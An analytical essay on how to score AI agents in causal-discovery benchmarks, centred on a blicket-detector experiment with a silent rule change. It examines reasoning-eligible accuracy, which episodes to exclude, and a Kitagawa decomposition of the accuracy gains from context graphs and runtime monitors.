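Few tasks have a simulator that can show exactly what an agent found. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, measured something similar with a language model as the judge. In their benchmark, ACED-Bench, agents investigate simulated systems whose causes are hidden. In one part, ACED-QUERY, an agent can request observations or run simulated interventions before it answers. For example, it might have to choose a medical screening policy that detects a disorder earlier without causing more false alarms.

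The judge marks a turn as strong evidence if the agent computed the right quantity and the result was adequate and supported the correct answer. An episode has strong evidence if at least one of its turns does. From this, Chen and colleagues calculate three measures:

acquisition = episodes with strong evidence ÷ all episodes

retention = correct episodes with strong evidence ÷ episodes with strong evidence

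ignored evidence = wrong episodes with strong evidence ÷ wrong episodes

Acquisition is an eligibility rate, and retention is a conditional accuracy. Ignored evidence reverses the condition and measures the share of failures that had strong evidence.

When agents had no limit on turns, retention was 91%, and 35% of the failed episodes had strong evidence. Retention is a share of the episodes with strong evidence, while the 35% is a share of all failures. For every 100 episodes with strong evidence, 91 were correct, and agents failed to use the evidence in the other 9. Those 9 were about 35% of all failures, so there must have been about 17 failures without strong evidence (9 ÷ 26 ≈ 35%).

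The two measures are related by

ignored evidence = acquisition × (1 − retention) ÷ (1 − raw accuracy)

The share of failures with ignored evidence can therefore rise when an agent improves. Suppose the agent gets better at answering without strong evidence, and those 17 failures fall to 8. The 9 failures with strong evidence are now 53% of all failures, although the agent uses strong evidence exactly as well as before. As agents approach the ceiling, the share of failures due to unsolvable tasks rises for the same reason.

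Breakdowns of errors by type need the same care. In *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents answer a series of questions about research papers, the last of them from memory, without tools. Memory errors made up a larger share of failures for GPT-5.2 than for some weaker models. But GPT-5.2 also had the highest success rate, and the researchers think it made more memory errors because it reached the memory stage more often. Comparing the models' memory would require dividing each model's memory errors by the number of its episodes that reached that stage.

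ACED-QUERY's figures are also less certain than those from the geochemistry study because they depend on the judge. On a sample of 48 turns, the judge agreed with a human about 85% of the time on whether the evidence was strong. This is reasonable agreement, but only 9 of the 100 episodes with strong evidence in the example were wrong, so mislabelling a few weak episodes as strong could noticeably raise the ignored-evidence figure.

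The other part of the benchmark, ACED-REPAIR, needs no such judge. The agent has 15 experiments to find out why a production system, such as a greenhouse, is underperforming, and then recommends a fix. A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the researchers found. Because the hidden system is a simulation, a program can grade every setting the agent tried as if it were the final recommendation. The table shows the percentage of all episodes in each model's first run that reached each milestone.

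| Model | Tested a control that affects the cause | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 |

Across all the models, agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but this conditional accuracy covers only the one episode in five in which they ran one. Failing to run a working fix is largely the agents' own doing, unlike being stopped by a blocked website, because choosing what to test is part of the task. The models also tended to miss different milestones. GPT-6 Astra nearly always tested a relevant control but often missed the right dose or combination, while Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test such a control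 on its own.

The 95% retention can't be calculated by dividing the last two columns. GPT-6.1 Sol ran a working fix in 44% of episodes and recommended one in 50%, which would give a retention of 114%. The second figure is higher because it includes episodes in which the agent recommended a working fix it had never run. Retention has to be calculated from the individual episodes, counting only those in which the agent had already run a working fix.

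## The rule-change experiment that introduced reasoning-eligible accuracy

Alderete and colleagues tested whether an agent can give up a rule it has worked out correctly once the rule stops holding. In their experiment, published in April 2026, an agent finds out by trial which objects switch on a machine. Partway through, the machine starts responding to different objects without warning. Agents that submit an answer before the change are always right, and those that submit at the moment of the change are always wrong, so reasoning-eligible accuracy excludes both kinds of episode and scores the rest.

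### The blicket detector

The machine is a version of the blicket detector, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. In an interview with CIFAR, Gopnik described it as a little box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on top. Those objects are called "blickets", a made-up word, and the child has to work out which objects are blickets.

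*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual detector that both children and computer agents can use. Two of its three objects, A and B, are blickets. The detector follows either a conjunctive rule, where both blickets are needed at once to activate it, or a disjunctive rule, where either one is enough.

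| On the detector | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | Off | On |
| C alone | Off | Off |
| A and B | On | On |
| A and C, or B and C | Off | On |
| A, B and C | On | On |

Conjunctive rules take more tests to learn. If A alone switches the detector on, A must be a blicket, but if A and B switch it on together, the cause could be A, B or the pair, so the learner has to try each object separately. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a version with four objects and a fixed rule. GPT-5 identified both the rule and the blickets in all 24 disjunctive trials and 22 of the 24 conjunctive ones, while deepseek-chat did so in 11 disjunctive trials and 1 conjunctive trial. The fixed-rule task still separates weak models from strong ones, but we can learn little more from it about the strongest.

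Alderete and colleagues found the same ceiling effect. All their agents solved the fixed-rule task every time, with either three or five objects. The comparison between the agents therefore relies on harder conditions, mainly one in which the rule changes partway through.

In the five-object version, the prompt names the objects and explains both rules. At each step the agent places or removes one object and sees whether the detector is on. It can submit an answer at any time within 75 steps. The answer is correct only if it gives both the right type of rule and the exact set of blickets.

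### A change without notice

In the main condition, the rule starts out conjunctive, for example with A and B as the blickets. After the agent has switched the detector on N times, the rule changes. Nothing in the prompt suggests that this can happen. In the easy version of the task, the new rule is disjunctive and C is the only blicket.

The following invented episode has N set to 3.

| Step | Action | On the detector | Result | Activations so far |
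|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place A | A | Off | 0 |
| 2 | Place B | A, B | On | 1 |
| 3 | Remove A | B | Off | 1 |
| 4 | Place A | A, B | On | 2 |
| 5 | Remove B | A | Off | 2 |
| 6 | Place B | A, B | On, and the rule changes | 3 |
| 7 | Remove A | B | Off | 3 |
| 8 | Place A | A, B | Off | 3 |
| 9–12 | Remove A and B, place D and E | D, E | Off | 3 |
| 13–15 | Remove D and E, place C | C | On | 4 |

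Whether the agent is correct depends on when it submits. If it answers "conjunctive, A and B" after step 3, it is correct, because the rule has not changed yet. If it gives the same answer right after step 6, it is wrong, although everything it has seen supports that answer. If it continues to step 15 and answers "disjunctive, C", it is correct again, because it noticed the change and worked out the new rule.

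Alderete and colleagues sort episodes into three classes by the number of activations.

| Class | Activations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-switch | Fewer than N | Correct |
| Exactly-N | N | Wrong |
| Reasoning-eligible | More than N | Depends on the agent |

reasoning-eligible accuracy = correct episodes with more than N activations ÷ all episodes with more than N activations

Pre-switch episodes are the environment-fixed successes here, and exactly-N episodes are the environment-fixed failures.

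Alderete and colleagues use a stricter criterion to count eligible episodes than the one they describe, which requires only that the agent saw some evidence after the change. At step 8 of the example, the agent has seen A and B fail together, but it has only three activations. It becomes eligible at step 15, once it has found something that works under the new rule, and for the easy rule, finding that is most of the problem. An agent that gave up between steps 8 and 15 would fall in the exactly-N class, so it is debatable whether the environment caused every failure in that class.

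Submitting early is also better reasoning than it may look. Alderete and colleagues write that an agent that has tested A and B separately and together must still test C, D and E. But if the rules in the prompt hold, the first three steps determine the answer. A and B activated the detector together but not separately, so the rule must be conjunctive and require both. It can't require C, D or E, because the detector activated without them. An agent has reason to test further only if it doubts the prompt, and each further activation brings the rule change closer.

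Under the easy rule, C is the only blicket, so "all the blickets" and "any blicket" both mean C. The two types of rule therefore behave identically, and no test can tell them apart. The answer key still requires "disjunctive", but the agents nearly always gave that answer, so the ambiguity can have lowered their scores only slightly.

### Three agents on one model

All three agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose their actions. The base agent gets only the task description.

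The graph agent also gets a context graph, a set of named stages that it moves through. The graph starts with four stages: exploring, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. At each turn, the prompt shows the current stage's objective, some guidelines and the stages the agent may go to next. To move, the agent names the next stage, and the control code accepts only moves that the graph allows.

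The full agent has the graph and four runtime monitors, which Alderete and colleagues call dynamic behaviors. After each step, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads a summary of the episode and the last five messages, each cut to 300 characters. It rates how well they match each monitor's condition on a scale from 0 to 10. A monitor fires at a score of 6 or above, at most once per episode, and adds a stage to the graph and a notice to the conversation. The rule-change monitor becomes active at step 10, and its condition is that a combination worked consistently and then stopped working. Its notice begins "The causal rule appears to have changed" and directs the agent to a new stage, where the guidelines are to retest every object. The full agent costs 30 to 50% more than the base agent for the same number of steps, mostly because of the extra calls to Haiku.

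The scaffolds include a good deal of help with the task itself. The graph's guidelines include advice to test different groupings and to consider what else might matter if a combination unexpectedly fails. The base agent got no such advice, and no agent got it as ordinary text without the graph. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the graph helped through its structure or through this advice.

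The monitors reveal more about the task to the agent. One responds to a long run of failures, and the other three look for a rule change, an effect of placement order and an element of chance, which are the three complications that the benchmark adds to the basic task. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that people wrote the monitors and that the agent selects among hypotheses prepared for it. Amigo sells a platform for healthcare agents, and its documentation lists context graphs and dynamic behaviors among its concepts. Alderete and colleagues also refer to a production version of their architecture, so the result has commercial value as well as scientific interest.

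### The easy rule: differences in timing

With the easy new rule and N set to 3, each agent ran 110 episodes in three batches.

| | Base | Graph | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-switch, correct | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Exactly-N, wrong | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| Eligible, correct | 79 | 74 | 94 |
| Eligible, wrong | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Raw accuracy | 87.3% | 77.3% | 89.1% |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 97.5% | 98.7% | 97.9% |

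Raw accuracy fell when the graph was added and recovered when the monitors were added, but almost none of either change reflects how well the agents handled the new rule. The graph agent had 11 fewer correct answers than the base agent because it had 12 more exactly-N failures and one fewer error in eligible episodes. The full agent had 13 more correct answers than the graph agent because it had 14 fewer exactly-N failures and one more eligible error.

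Exactly-N failures also account for much of the variation in raw accuracy between batches. The base agent's raw accuracy was 76.7% in the first batch, 93.3% in the second and 90.0% in the third. It stopped at exactly three activations in 7 of 30 episodes in the first batch, compared with 2 of 30 in the second and 3 of 50 in the third. Its reasoning-eligible accuracy was at least 94.7% in every batch.

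All three agents score close to 100% on reasoning-eligible accuracy, so the conditional measure has a ceiling effect too. Excluding the fixed outcomes removed a misleading difference between the agents, but the remaining problem was too easy to show whether they differed in reasoning, because an agent that had already found C had little left to infer.

These results also qualify Alderete and colleagues' claim that the rule-change monitor's firing is a necessary condition for adaptation. In five sets of episodes, including some from a three-object pilot, the monitor fired in all 132 episodes in which the full agent solved the new rule. However, the base and graph agents solved 153 of their 156 eligible episodes without monitors. The monitor reliably detects that something has changed, but Sonnet 4.5 could usually detect it unaided.

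### Moving the change from three activations to five

For one of the three batches, each agent ran 50 more episodes in which only N was different, so that the easy rule took effect after five activations.

| | Base | Graph | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-switch, correct | 47 | 41 | 23 |
| Exactly-N, wrong | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Eligible, correct | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Eligible, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw accuracy | 100% | 90% | 84% |
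| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The base agent got a perfect raw score, but it faced a changed rule in only three of its 50 episodes. A calibration run had suggested that it tends to stop after about four activations, so with N at 5 it usually finishes before the rule changes. The full agent experimented for longer, reached the new rule in 19 episodes and solved it every time. Its raw score was the lowest because longer experiments gave it more chances to stop at exactly five activations.

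The ranking by raw score is therefore the reverse of the ranking by how often each agent coped with the change. Someone who saw only the raw scores could conclude that the monitors harm an agent's ability to revise a rule, even though the base agent had hardly used that ability.

Reasoning-eligible accuracy corrects this false impression but does not rank the agents, because all three score 100%. Some of these scores are also much less certain than others. The 95% Wilson interval has a lower bound of 44% for 3 correct out of 3, and 83% for 19 out of 19. The eligibility rates of 6%, 8% and 38% are the most informative result in this part of the experiment. They measure how long each agent keeps testing, which a user might care about as much as its accuracy.

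### A rule that takes work to find

Alderete and colleagues made the new rule harder so that scores in eligible episodes would fall. They tested conjunctive rules with two or three blickets in a trial of 120 episodes. When the new blickets were C, D and E, the base agent's reasoning-eligible accuracy fell to 80%, while the full agent's stayed at 100%. The researchers chose this rule for the main comparison.

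There are ten ways to choose three objects out of five. An agent that works in order can find the right three quickly, in about a dozen steps. It puts all five objects on the detector, which comes on, and then takes them off one at a time. The detector stays on when A or B is removed, so neither is necessary. It goes off when C, D or E is removed, so each of those is necessary. An agent that stops after seeing the detector come on with all five objects will name too many blickets.

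Each agent ran 50 episodes of up to 75 steps.

| | Base | Graph | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-switch, correct | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Exactly-N, wrong | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Eligible, correct | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Eligible, wrong | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Raw accuracy | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 73.3% | 93.9% | 95.3% |

The base and graph agents differ by only two points in raw accuracy, but by 20.6 points in accuracy on eligible episodes (p = 0.038). Part of the larger gap could come from differences between the two sets of eligible episodes, since each agent's choices determined which of its episodes were eligible.

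In all eight of its eligible failures, the base agent answered that all five objects were blickets. It never went back to A and B, so it had noticed the change but had not narrowed down the new set. An agent that doesn't test systematically is likely to make this mistake, and the graph's instructions are largely about testing combinations. This makes it more plausible that the graph improved the agent's search and that the gap isn't just an accident of which episodes counted.

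The graph also made the agent more likely to trigger the rule change, which occurred in 37 of the base agent's episodes, 47 of the graph agent's and 46 of the full agent's. Of those episodes, 19% ended at exactly N activations for the base agent, 30% for the graph agent and 7% for the full agent. The drop in exactly-N failures between the graph and full agents, from 14 to 3, is the clearest difference in the experiment (p = 0.003). Alderete and colleagues attribute the drop to the rule-change monitor, though the monitor can react only after the agent has seen the old combination fail.

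They conclude from these results that the two components have separate effects: the graph improves reasoning about the new rule, and the monitors help the agent get to the point of reasoning about it. The evidence for the graph's effect is reasonable. The evidence that monitors don't improve reasoning is weak, because the graph agent was already at 93.9%, so the monitors could add at most 6.1 points. The harder rule removed the ceiling effect for the base agent but not for the other two. A still harder rule might show that the monitors also improve reasoning.

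### How much of each gap comes from reasoning

Alderete and colleagues report one effect as a change in reasoning-eligible accuracy and the other as a change in the exactly-N rate. They did not convert the effects to points of raw accuracy, but their counts make this possible.

The method comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. Two countries can have different death rates because people of the same age die at different rates or because one country has more old people. Kitagawa's method divides the difference between these two causes. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formula in a form that uses simple averages of the two groups as weights. With classes of episode in place of age groups, it becomes

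quality effect = sum over classes of (average share of episodes × change in accuracy)

mix effect = sum over classes of (change in share of episodes × average accuracy)

The two effects add up exactly to the change in raw accuracy. Pre-switch accuracy is always 100% and exactly-N accuracy always 0%, so the quality effect comes only from eligible episodes. These make up 60% of the base agent's episodes and 66% of the graph agent's, an average of 63%. From base to graph, in percentage points:

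quality effect = 0.63 × (93.9 − 73.3) = +13.0

mix effect = (0.06 − 0.26) × 100 + (0.28 − 0.14) × 0 + (0.66 − 0.60) × 83.6 = −15.0

From graph to full, the average share of eligible episodes is 76%:

quality effect = 0.76 × (95.3 − 93.9) = +1.1

mix effect = (0.08 − 0.06) × 100 + (0.06 − 0.28) × 0 + (0.86 − 0.66) × 94.6 = +20.9

| Step | Quality | Episode mix | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to graph | +13.0 | −15.0 | −2.0 |
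| Graph to full | +1.1 | +20.9 | +22.0 |

The base and graph agents nearly tie because two large effects almost cancel. The graph agent solved the new rule more often when it reached it, but fewer of its episodes ended safely before the change and more ended right at the change. The choice of weights matters little here. The quality effect is 12.4 points using the base agent's share of eligible episodes instead of the average, and 13.6 using the graph agent's share.

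Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, warn against dividing the mix effect among classes, because only the total has a clear meaning. In the base-to-graph calculation, for example, counting successes appears to attribute a loss of 20 points to the missing pre-switch successes and nothing to the extra exactly-N failures. Counting failures instead attributes 14 of the 15 points to the exactly-N class and none to the pre-switch class. The total is the same either way. An episode that leaves one class has to enter another, so neither class's share can change by itself.

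### What the figure of 94% refers to

In their abstract, Alderete and colleagues attribute 94% of "the accuracy gain" to the context graph. The figure is a share of the gain in reasoning-eligible accuracy:

(93.9 − 73.3) ÷ (95.3 − 73.3) = 20.6 ÷ 22.0 = 94%

The full agent's raw accuracy is 20 points higher than the base agent's. Adding the graph lowered the score by 2 points, and adding the monitors raised it by 22. Someone who read the 94% as a share of all the extra correct answers, and so installed the graph without the monitors, would have gotten a slightly lower score on this benchmark.

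The graph is still important, because better performance in eligible episodes accounts for most of the 20-point improvement by either calculation below, and nearly all of that gain came with the graph. The monitors removed the losses that had been hiding it. Kitagawa's method, applied directly to the base and full agents, attributes 16.1 points to quality and 3.9 to episode mix. Adding up the two separate steps gives 14.1 and 5.9, because the steps use different weights.

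This experiment can't show what the monitors would do alone, because they work by adding stages to a graph, and no agent had monitors without one. A version that only delivered the notices would be possible in principle, and it would show whether telling the agent that the rule had changed is enough.

### Fewer steps

The base and full agents also ran for 25 episodes each with a limit of 50 steps instead of 75. The base agent's results hardly changed. Its raw accuracy went from 70% to 68%, and it was correct in 12 of 15 eligible episodes, compared with 22 of 30 before. The full agent's raw accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

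Alderete and colleagues attribute the full agent's fall to exactly-N failures and not to worse reasoning. The counts support this only in part.

| Full agent's failures | 75 steps (50 episodes) | 50 steps (25 episodes) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly-N | 3 (6%) | 4 (16%) | +10 |
| Eligible, wrong | 2 (4%) | 2 (8%) | +4 |
| In neither class | 0 | 1 (4%) | +4 |
| All | 5 (10%) | 7 (28%) | +18 |

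Exactly-N failures account for 10 of the 18 points. Another 4 come from eligible episodes, where accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90.0%, although a difference this size could easily be chance in such a small sample.

The last 4 points come from a single episode that doesn't fit the published counts. Of the 25 episodes, 20 were eligible and 4 were exactly-N, so the remaining one should be a pre-switch episode, which agents are supposed to always get right. But all 18 of the agent's correct answers were in eligible episodes, so it failed this one. The agent may have run out of steps before it submitted anything, in which case pre-switch episodes always succeed only for agents that give an answer. The mismatch could also be a counting error. One episode makes little difference to the findings.

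### Other surprises, other models

Alderete and colleagues tried two further complications, and neither scaffold helped much with either. In one, the right combination switches the detector on only 70% of the time. The base and graph agents each got 23 of 30 episodes right, and the full agent got 22. The monitor for chance fired in 77% of episodes, but the stage it added offered no method for weighing repeated results. The agent could therefore identify the detector as unreliable but couldn't distinguish a blicket that had failed to work from an object that never works.

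In the other, the blickets work only if the agent places them in a certain order. All the agents scored near the ceiling in an early version. In a later one, the base agent got 20% right and the full agent 30%, which is not a significant difference with 30 episodes each. The researchers found no stable setting between too easy and too hard. They take these null results as evidence that their scaffolds help specifically when an agent has to revise its idea of what kind of rule applies. The results at least count against the simpler explanation that any extra prompting would have raised the scores.

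These results all come from one family of models, and others may respond differently to a silent change. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) changed mid-session which of several interchangeable tools was reliable. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices.

The kind of change matters too. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to notice both when different factors replaced the ones that had mattered and when a factor's effect reversed. They caught the replacements but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and caught the reversal but missed the replacements in 4.1%. The detector's new rules replace the objects that matter but never turn a helpful object into a harmful one, so they test the kind of revision those agents found easier.

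## Whether an excluded failure is really not the agent's

Reasoning-eligible accuracy leaves out every episode that ends at exactly N activations, and all of those episodes are failures. Alderete and colleagues call them a structural trap and "not a failure of reasoning". Their main finding depends on this judgment. Suppose the exactly-N failures under the harder rule, which requires C, D and E together, did count against the agents. The success rates among all episodes in which the rule changed would be

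base: 22 ÷ 37 = 59.5%

graph: 31 ÷ 47 = 66.0%

full: 41 ÷ 46 = 89.1%

The graph agent's lead over the base agent would shrink from 20.6 points to 6.5. The graph's share of the full agent's gain would fall from 94% to 22%, and the monitors would account for most of the gain.

### The argument for leaving them out

The case for exclusion can be set out in three premises.

1. The agent saw no evidence of the new rule.
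2. It had no reason to look for any.
3. A wrong answer counts against an agent's reasoning only if the evidence it had, or had reason to seek, favored a different answer.

If all three hold, the failure says nothing about how well the agent reasons.

The argument is strongest when the agent has finished its work before the change. Five objects allow 31 possible sets of blickets. With two types of rule, that gives 62 answers but only 57 distinguishable rules, because the two types coincide for a single blicket. Once the agent has tested A and B separately and together, only one of the 57 fits the results. If the agent repeats the pair until the third activation and then submits, its answer is wrong, although it would have been right one activation earlier. A perfect reasoner who believed the prompt would fail in the same way.

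The agents' answers fit this description. There were 33 exactly-N failures under the harder rule, including those in the runs with fewer steps, and the agent answered A and B in every one.

The argument resembles a familiar one about blame. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. The doctor caused the death but may not be to blame if he didn't know about the side effect. Chockler and Halpern's earlier paper, *Responsibility and blame*, defines the degree of blame as the agent's expected responsibility for the outcome, given what it believed before it acted. If an agent believes there is a 1% chance that the rule has changed since its last test, its blame for submitting is at most about 1%. But Halpern adds that a court may care more about what the doctor should have known than about what he knew, and the same question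 arises for the agent.

### Did the agent see any evidence?

The published condition counts only activations, but a test that leaves the detector off is also evidence. In the invented episode from the previous section, the rule changed from "A and B" to "C" at step 6. The last column below shows how many of the 57 rules fit the results since then.

| Step | On the detector | Result | Activations | Rules that still fit |
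|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B | On, and the rule changes | 3 | 57 |
| 7 | B | Off | 3 | 41 |
| 8 | A, B | Off | 3 | 32 |
| 12 | D, E | Off | 3 | 25 |
| 15 | C | On | 4 | 1 |

An agent can't detect the change at step 7, because B alone did nothing under the old rule either. But an agent that stops between steps 8 and 15 has seen evidence against the old rule and is still excluded. The activation that makes an agent eligible also rules out every rule but one, so in this episode an agent qualifies for the test by solving it.

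Under the harder rule, only four of the 31 combinations of objects switch the detector on, namely those that include C, D and E. An eligible agent has therefore already partly succeeded by finding a working set, but it may have learned little from the test that worked. Suppose it starts with A and B and adds C, D and E in turn. The detector stays off until E is added. The failed tests cut the 57 possible rules to 16, and the successful one rules out no more, because all five objects together activate the detector under any rule. Whether an agent has activated the detector is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence it has.

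Counting the rules that remain possible after an agent's tests would be a better measure. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, did this for language models on a detector with eight objects. An agent's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the amount of uncertainty its tests removed, and a correlation of −0.35 with the number of steps it took. Kosoy and colleagues had applied a similar standard to children, checking whether each child's own tests were enough for an ideal reasoner to identify the blickets.

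Alderete and colleagues state that agents in the exactly-N class submitted before observing anything under the new rule. This doesn't follow from the activation count, and they don't report how many tests those agents ran after the change. Their other results give mixed evidence. No eligible episode under the harder rule ended with the answer A and B, which suggests that agents drop the old answer once they have seen it fail. The 33 agents that gave that answer therefore probably hadn't seen it fail.

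With the easy rule and N set to 5, however, the rule-change monitor fired in 21 of the full agent's episodes, but only 19 were eligible, and the agent solved all 19. Alderete and colleagues say that whenever the monitor fired and the agent still failed, the monitor had correctly detected the change and the agent had then misidentified the new rule or run out of steps. If so, the agent had seen evidence of the change in two of the eight exactly-N failures. Counting those two as eligible would lower the full agent's score from 100% to 90.5% (19 of 21). The monitor may also have fired by mistake, since it is a small language model reading a summary. The episode logs would show which happened, because they record every response from the monitor. The researchers plan to release them once a venue accepts the paper.

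### Did it have a reason to look?

An agent chooses when to submit, and adding the monitors cut exactly-N failures from 28% of episodes to 6%. The agent's design therefore affects how often it fails in this way, but the agents without monitors didn't necessarily reason badly. A warning label on the drug would also have prevented the patient's death, by giving the doctor information he lacked. The monitor's notice likewise gives the agent evidence that the rule has changed.

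It is also unclear how the monitor could have produced the drop, since it can react only after the agent has seen the old pair fail. If the graph agent's 14 exactly-N failures all came before it had retested the pair, the monitor could not have prevented them by detecting the change, and the drop would need another explanation, such as false alarms that happened to keep the agent testing. If the monitor did prevent such failures by detecting the change, then agents sometimes see the old pair fail and would submit anyway without the monitor, so some of the excluded failures probably do contain evidence of the change. The researchers' explanation for the drop is therefore hard to reconcile with their reason for excluding the failures.

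In the agent's defense, the prompt gives no hint of a change and tells the agent to submit when it is confident. Rechecking can also do harm. Suppose N is 3 and an agent always repeats the working pair once before it submits. If it would otherwise have stopped at three activations, it now sees the pair fail and can look for the new rule. If it would have stopped at two, the recheck is the third activation, which triggers the change and makes its correct answer wrong. More rechecks don't remove the problem, because the last one may trigger the change.

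Looking can hurt an agent's performance in other settings too. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built a game in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent it from changing the fact it needs to change. Four of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes and succeeded less often as a result.

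An agent can also have good reason to stop but stop for a different reason. The base agent tends to stop after about four activations, perhaps because the evidence is conclusive by then or perhaps just out of habit. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) notes that success can't show which explanation is right, since an agent that stops at a fixed point can succeed as often as one that weighs its evidence. The small models in that study recognized that a source was returning useless results and mostly kept querying it anyway. A suitable test for the detector would hold the number of activations fixed and vary how conclusive the earlier tests were. If the agent stopped at the same point regardless, its exactly-N failures would reflect a habit that happened to agree with the evidence.

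### When stopping early is the agent's fault

In other tasks, agents do stop too early. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gather visual evidence before they answer. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. If it answers while two of the four cups remain possible, it is only guessing. The simulator can calculate the exact probability of each answer from what the agent has seen, and the researchers call the evidence sufficient when the most likely answer reaches 95%. In RoboQuest, one of their three benchmarks, the evidence is sufficient when the agent has seen that every requirement of the task is met.

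Before each action, the agents listed the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and an untrained agent had listed several answers, it still submitted one on 3–68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. Training that rewarded agents for continuing in such cases cut this rate to 0.1–2.2%, and accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average.

Sin and colleagues split the gain with a formula like Kitagawa's, grouping episodes by how much evidence the agent had when it answered.

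| Benchmark | Points gained by answering with more evidence | Points gained with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +26.7 | −8.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | +15.8 | −2.8 |
| RoboQuest | +31.8 | +0.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from stopping later. A score that counted only answers given with sufficient evidence would not have shown it, and on HiddenGames would have shown a decline. Routinely excluding early stops can therefore leave the ability that matters most out of the score.

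Exactly-N failures look less serious by their standard, however. An agent that has tested A and B separately and together has enough evidence, as long as the rule is fixed. The base agent's eight eligible failures, in which it named all five objects, look worse. If it reached all five by adding objects in turn, as in the earlier example, 16 rules still fitted the evidence. By this standard, the failures that reasoning-eligible accuracy counts are better examples of stopping too early than those it leaves out. But the hidden answer in these simulators never changes during an episode, so the standard doesn't cover how seriously an agent should take the possibility of a change.

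*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" only for cases where settling early prevents a useful revision, a definition that covers such changes. An exactly-N stop fits, however good the evidence was at the time. Alderete and colleagues use similar language when they credit the monitors with "preventing premature commitment to outdated hypotheses". They thus treat deciding when to stop as a skill, while holding that the failures stopping causes are not failures of reasoning. Both can be true if reasoning means only drawing conclusions from the evidence one has, as it has in this report. If reasoning also includes deciding what to check, an exactly-N failure can count against an agent, but only if the agent had some reason to check.

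### An agent too quick to be scored

Excluding the early successes needs a separate justification. Alderete and colleagues call them "trivially correct", but an agent that submits before the change still has to find the first rule. Sonnet 4.5 always found the rule when it stayed fixed, but some of the models that Samiei and colleagues tested rarely found a conjunctive rule. A better reason to exclude early successes is that they don't test whether the agent can revise a rule.

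Suppose an agent always identifies the first rule and submits at its second activation. It tests A, then A and B, then B, and then A and B again to confirm. The agent's score depends entirely on when the rule changes.

| Rule changes after | What happens | Raw accuracy | Reasoning-eligible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 activations | It submits before the change | 100% | Undefined |
| 2 activations | It submits right after the change | 0% | Undefined |
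| 1 activation | Its confirming test fails, so it has to search again | Depends on the agent | Defined if it finds a new working set |

In the first two rows, the agent has the same evidence and gives the same answer, yet its raw accuracy goes from perfect to zero. This is a good reason to leave both kinds of episode out of a measure of revision. But if an agent has no eligible episodes, its conditional score is zero divided by zero, which doesn't show whether it revises well or badly. Moving the change to the first activation would make this agent face contrary evidence, but other agents might then submit before testing the old rule again.

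### What a buyer and a researcher need

Someone choosing an agent cares about every failure. Alderete and colleagues compare their task to a treatment protocol that stops working when a patient's condition changes. The outdated treatment doesn't work for the patient even if the agent had no reason to suspect a change. Sin and colleagues note that users usually can't check how an agent reached its answer, so they can't set aside the answers it gave too early. For such a user, the full agent's 90% raw accuracy under the harder rule is much better than the graph agent's 68%, even though their reasoning-eligible accuracies are nearly equal.

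Raw accuracy on this benchmark still doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail in use, because the imaginary quick agent scores 100% or 0% depending on a setting the experimenters chose. A buyer would want to know how often rules change where the agent will be used, how much notice there is and what a recheck costs.

A researcher who wants to improve the agents needs to know which ability failed. Under the harder rule, the base agent failed 15 times, 8 of them after it had found a working set. The graph agent failed 16 times, 2 of them after it had found one. Better search would help the base agent more. The graph agent mainly needs a better way to decide when to stop, or a warning that rules can change.

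School testing has a similar dispute over pupils who skip questions or run out of time. In 2021, according to Freie Universität Berlin, Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier proposed reporting this behavior alongside performance. They point out that country rankings can change with the weight given to each. For the detector, this would mean reporting both how often agents stop at exactly N activations and how well they handle the new rule, as Alderete and colleagues do. Readers can be misled if they treat the second figure as a measure of the agent's overall performance.

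### What an eligibility rule has to state

Whether an exactly-N failure should count depends on the ability being tested, so an eligibility rule has to name that ability. It also has to state what evidence the agent must have seen and who controls whether an episode meets the condition. At least three rules are reasonable for the detector.

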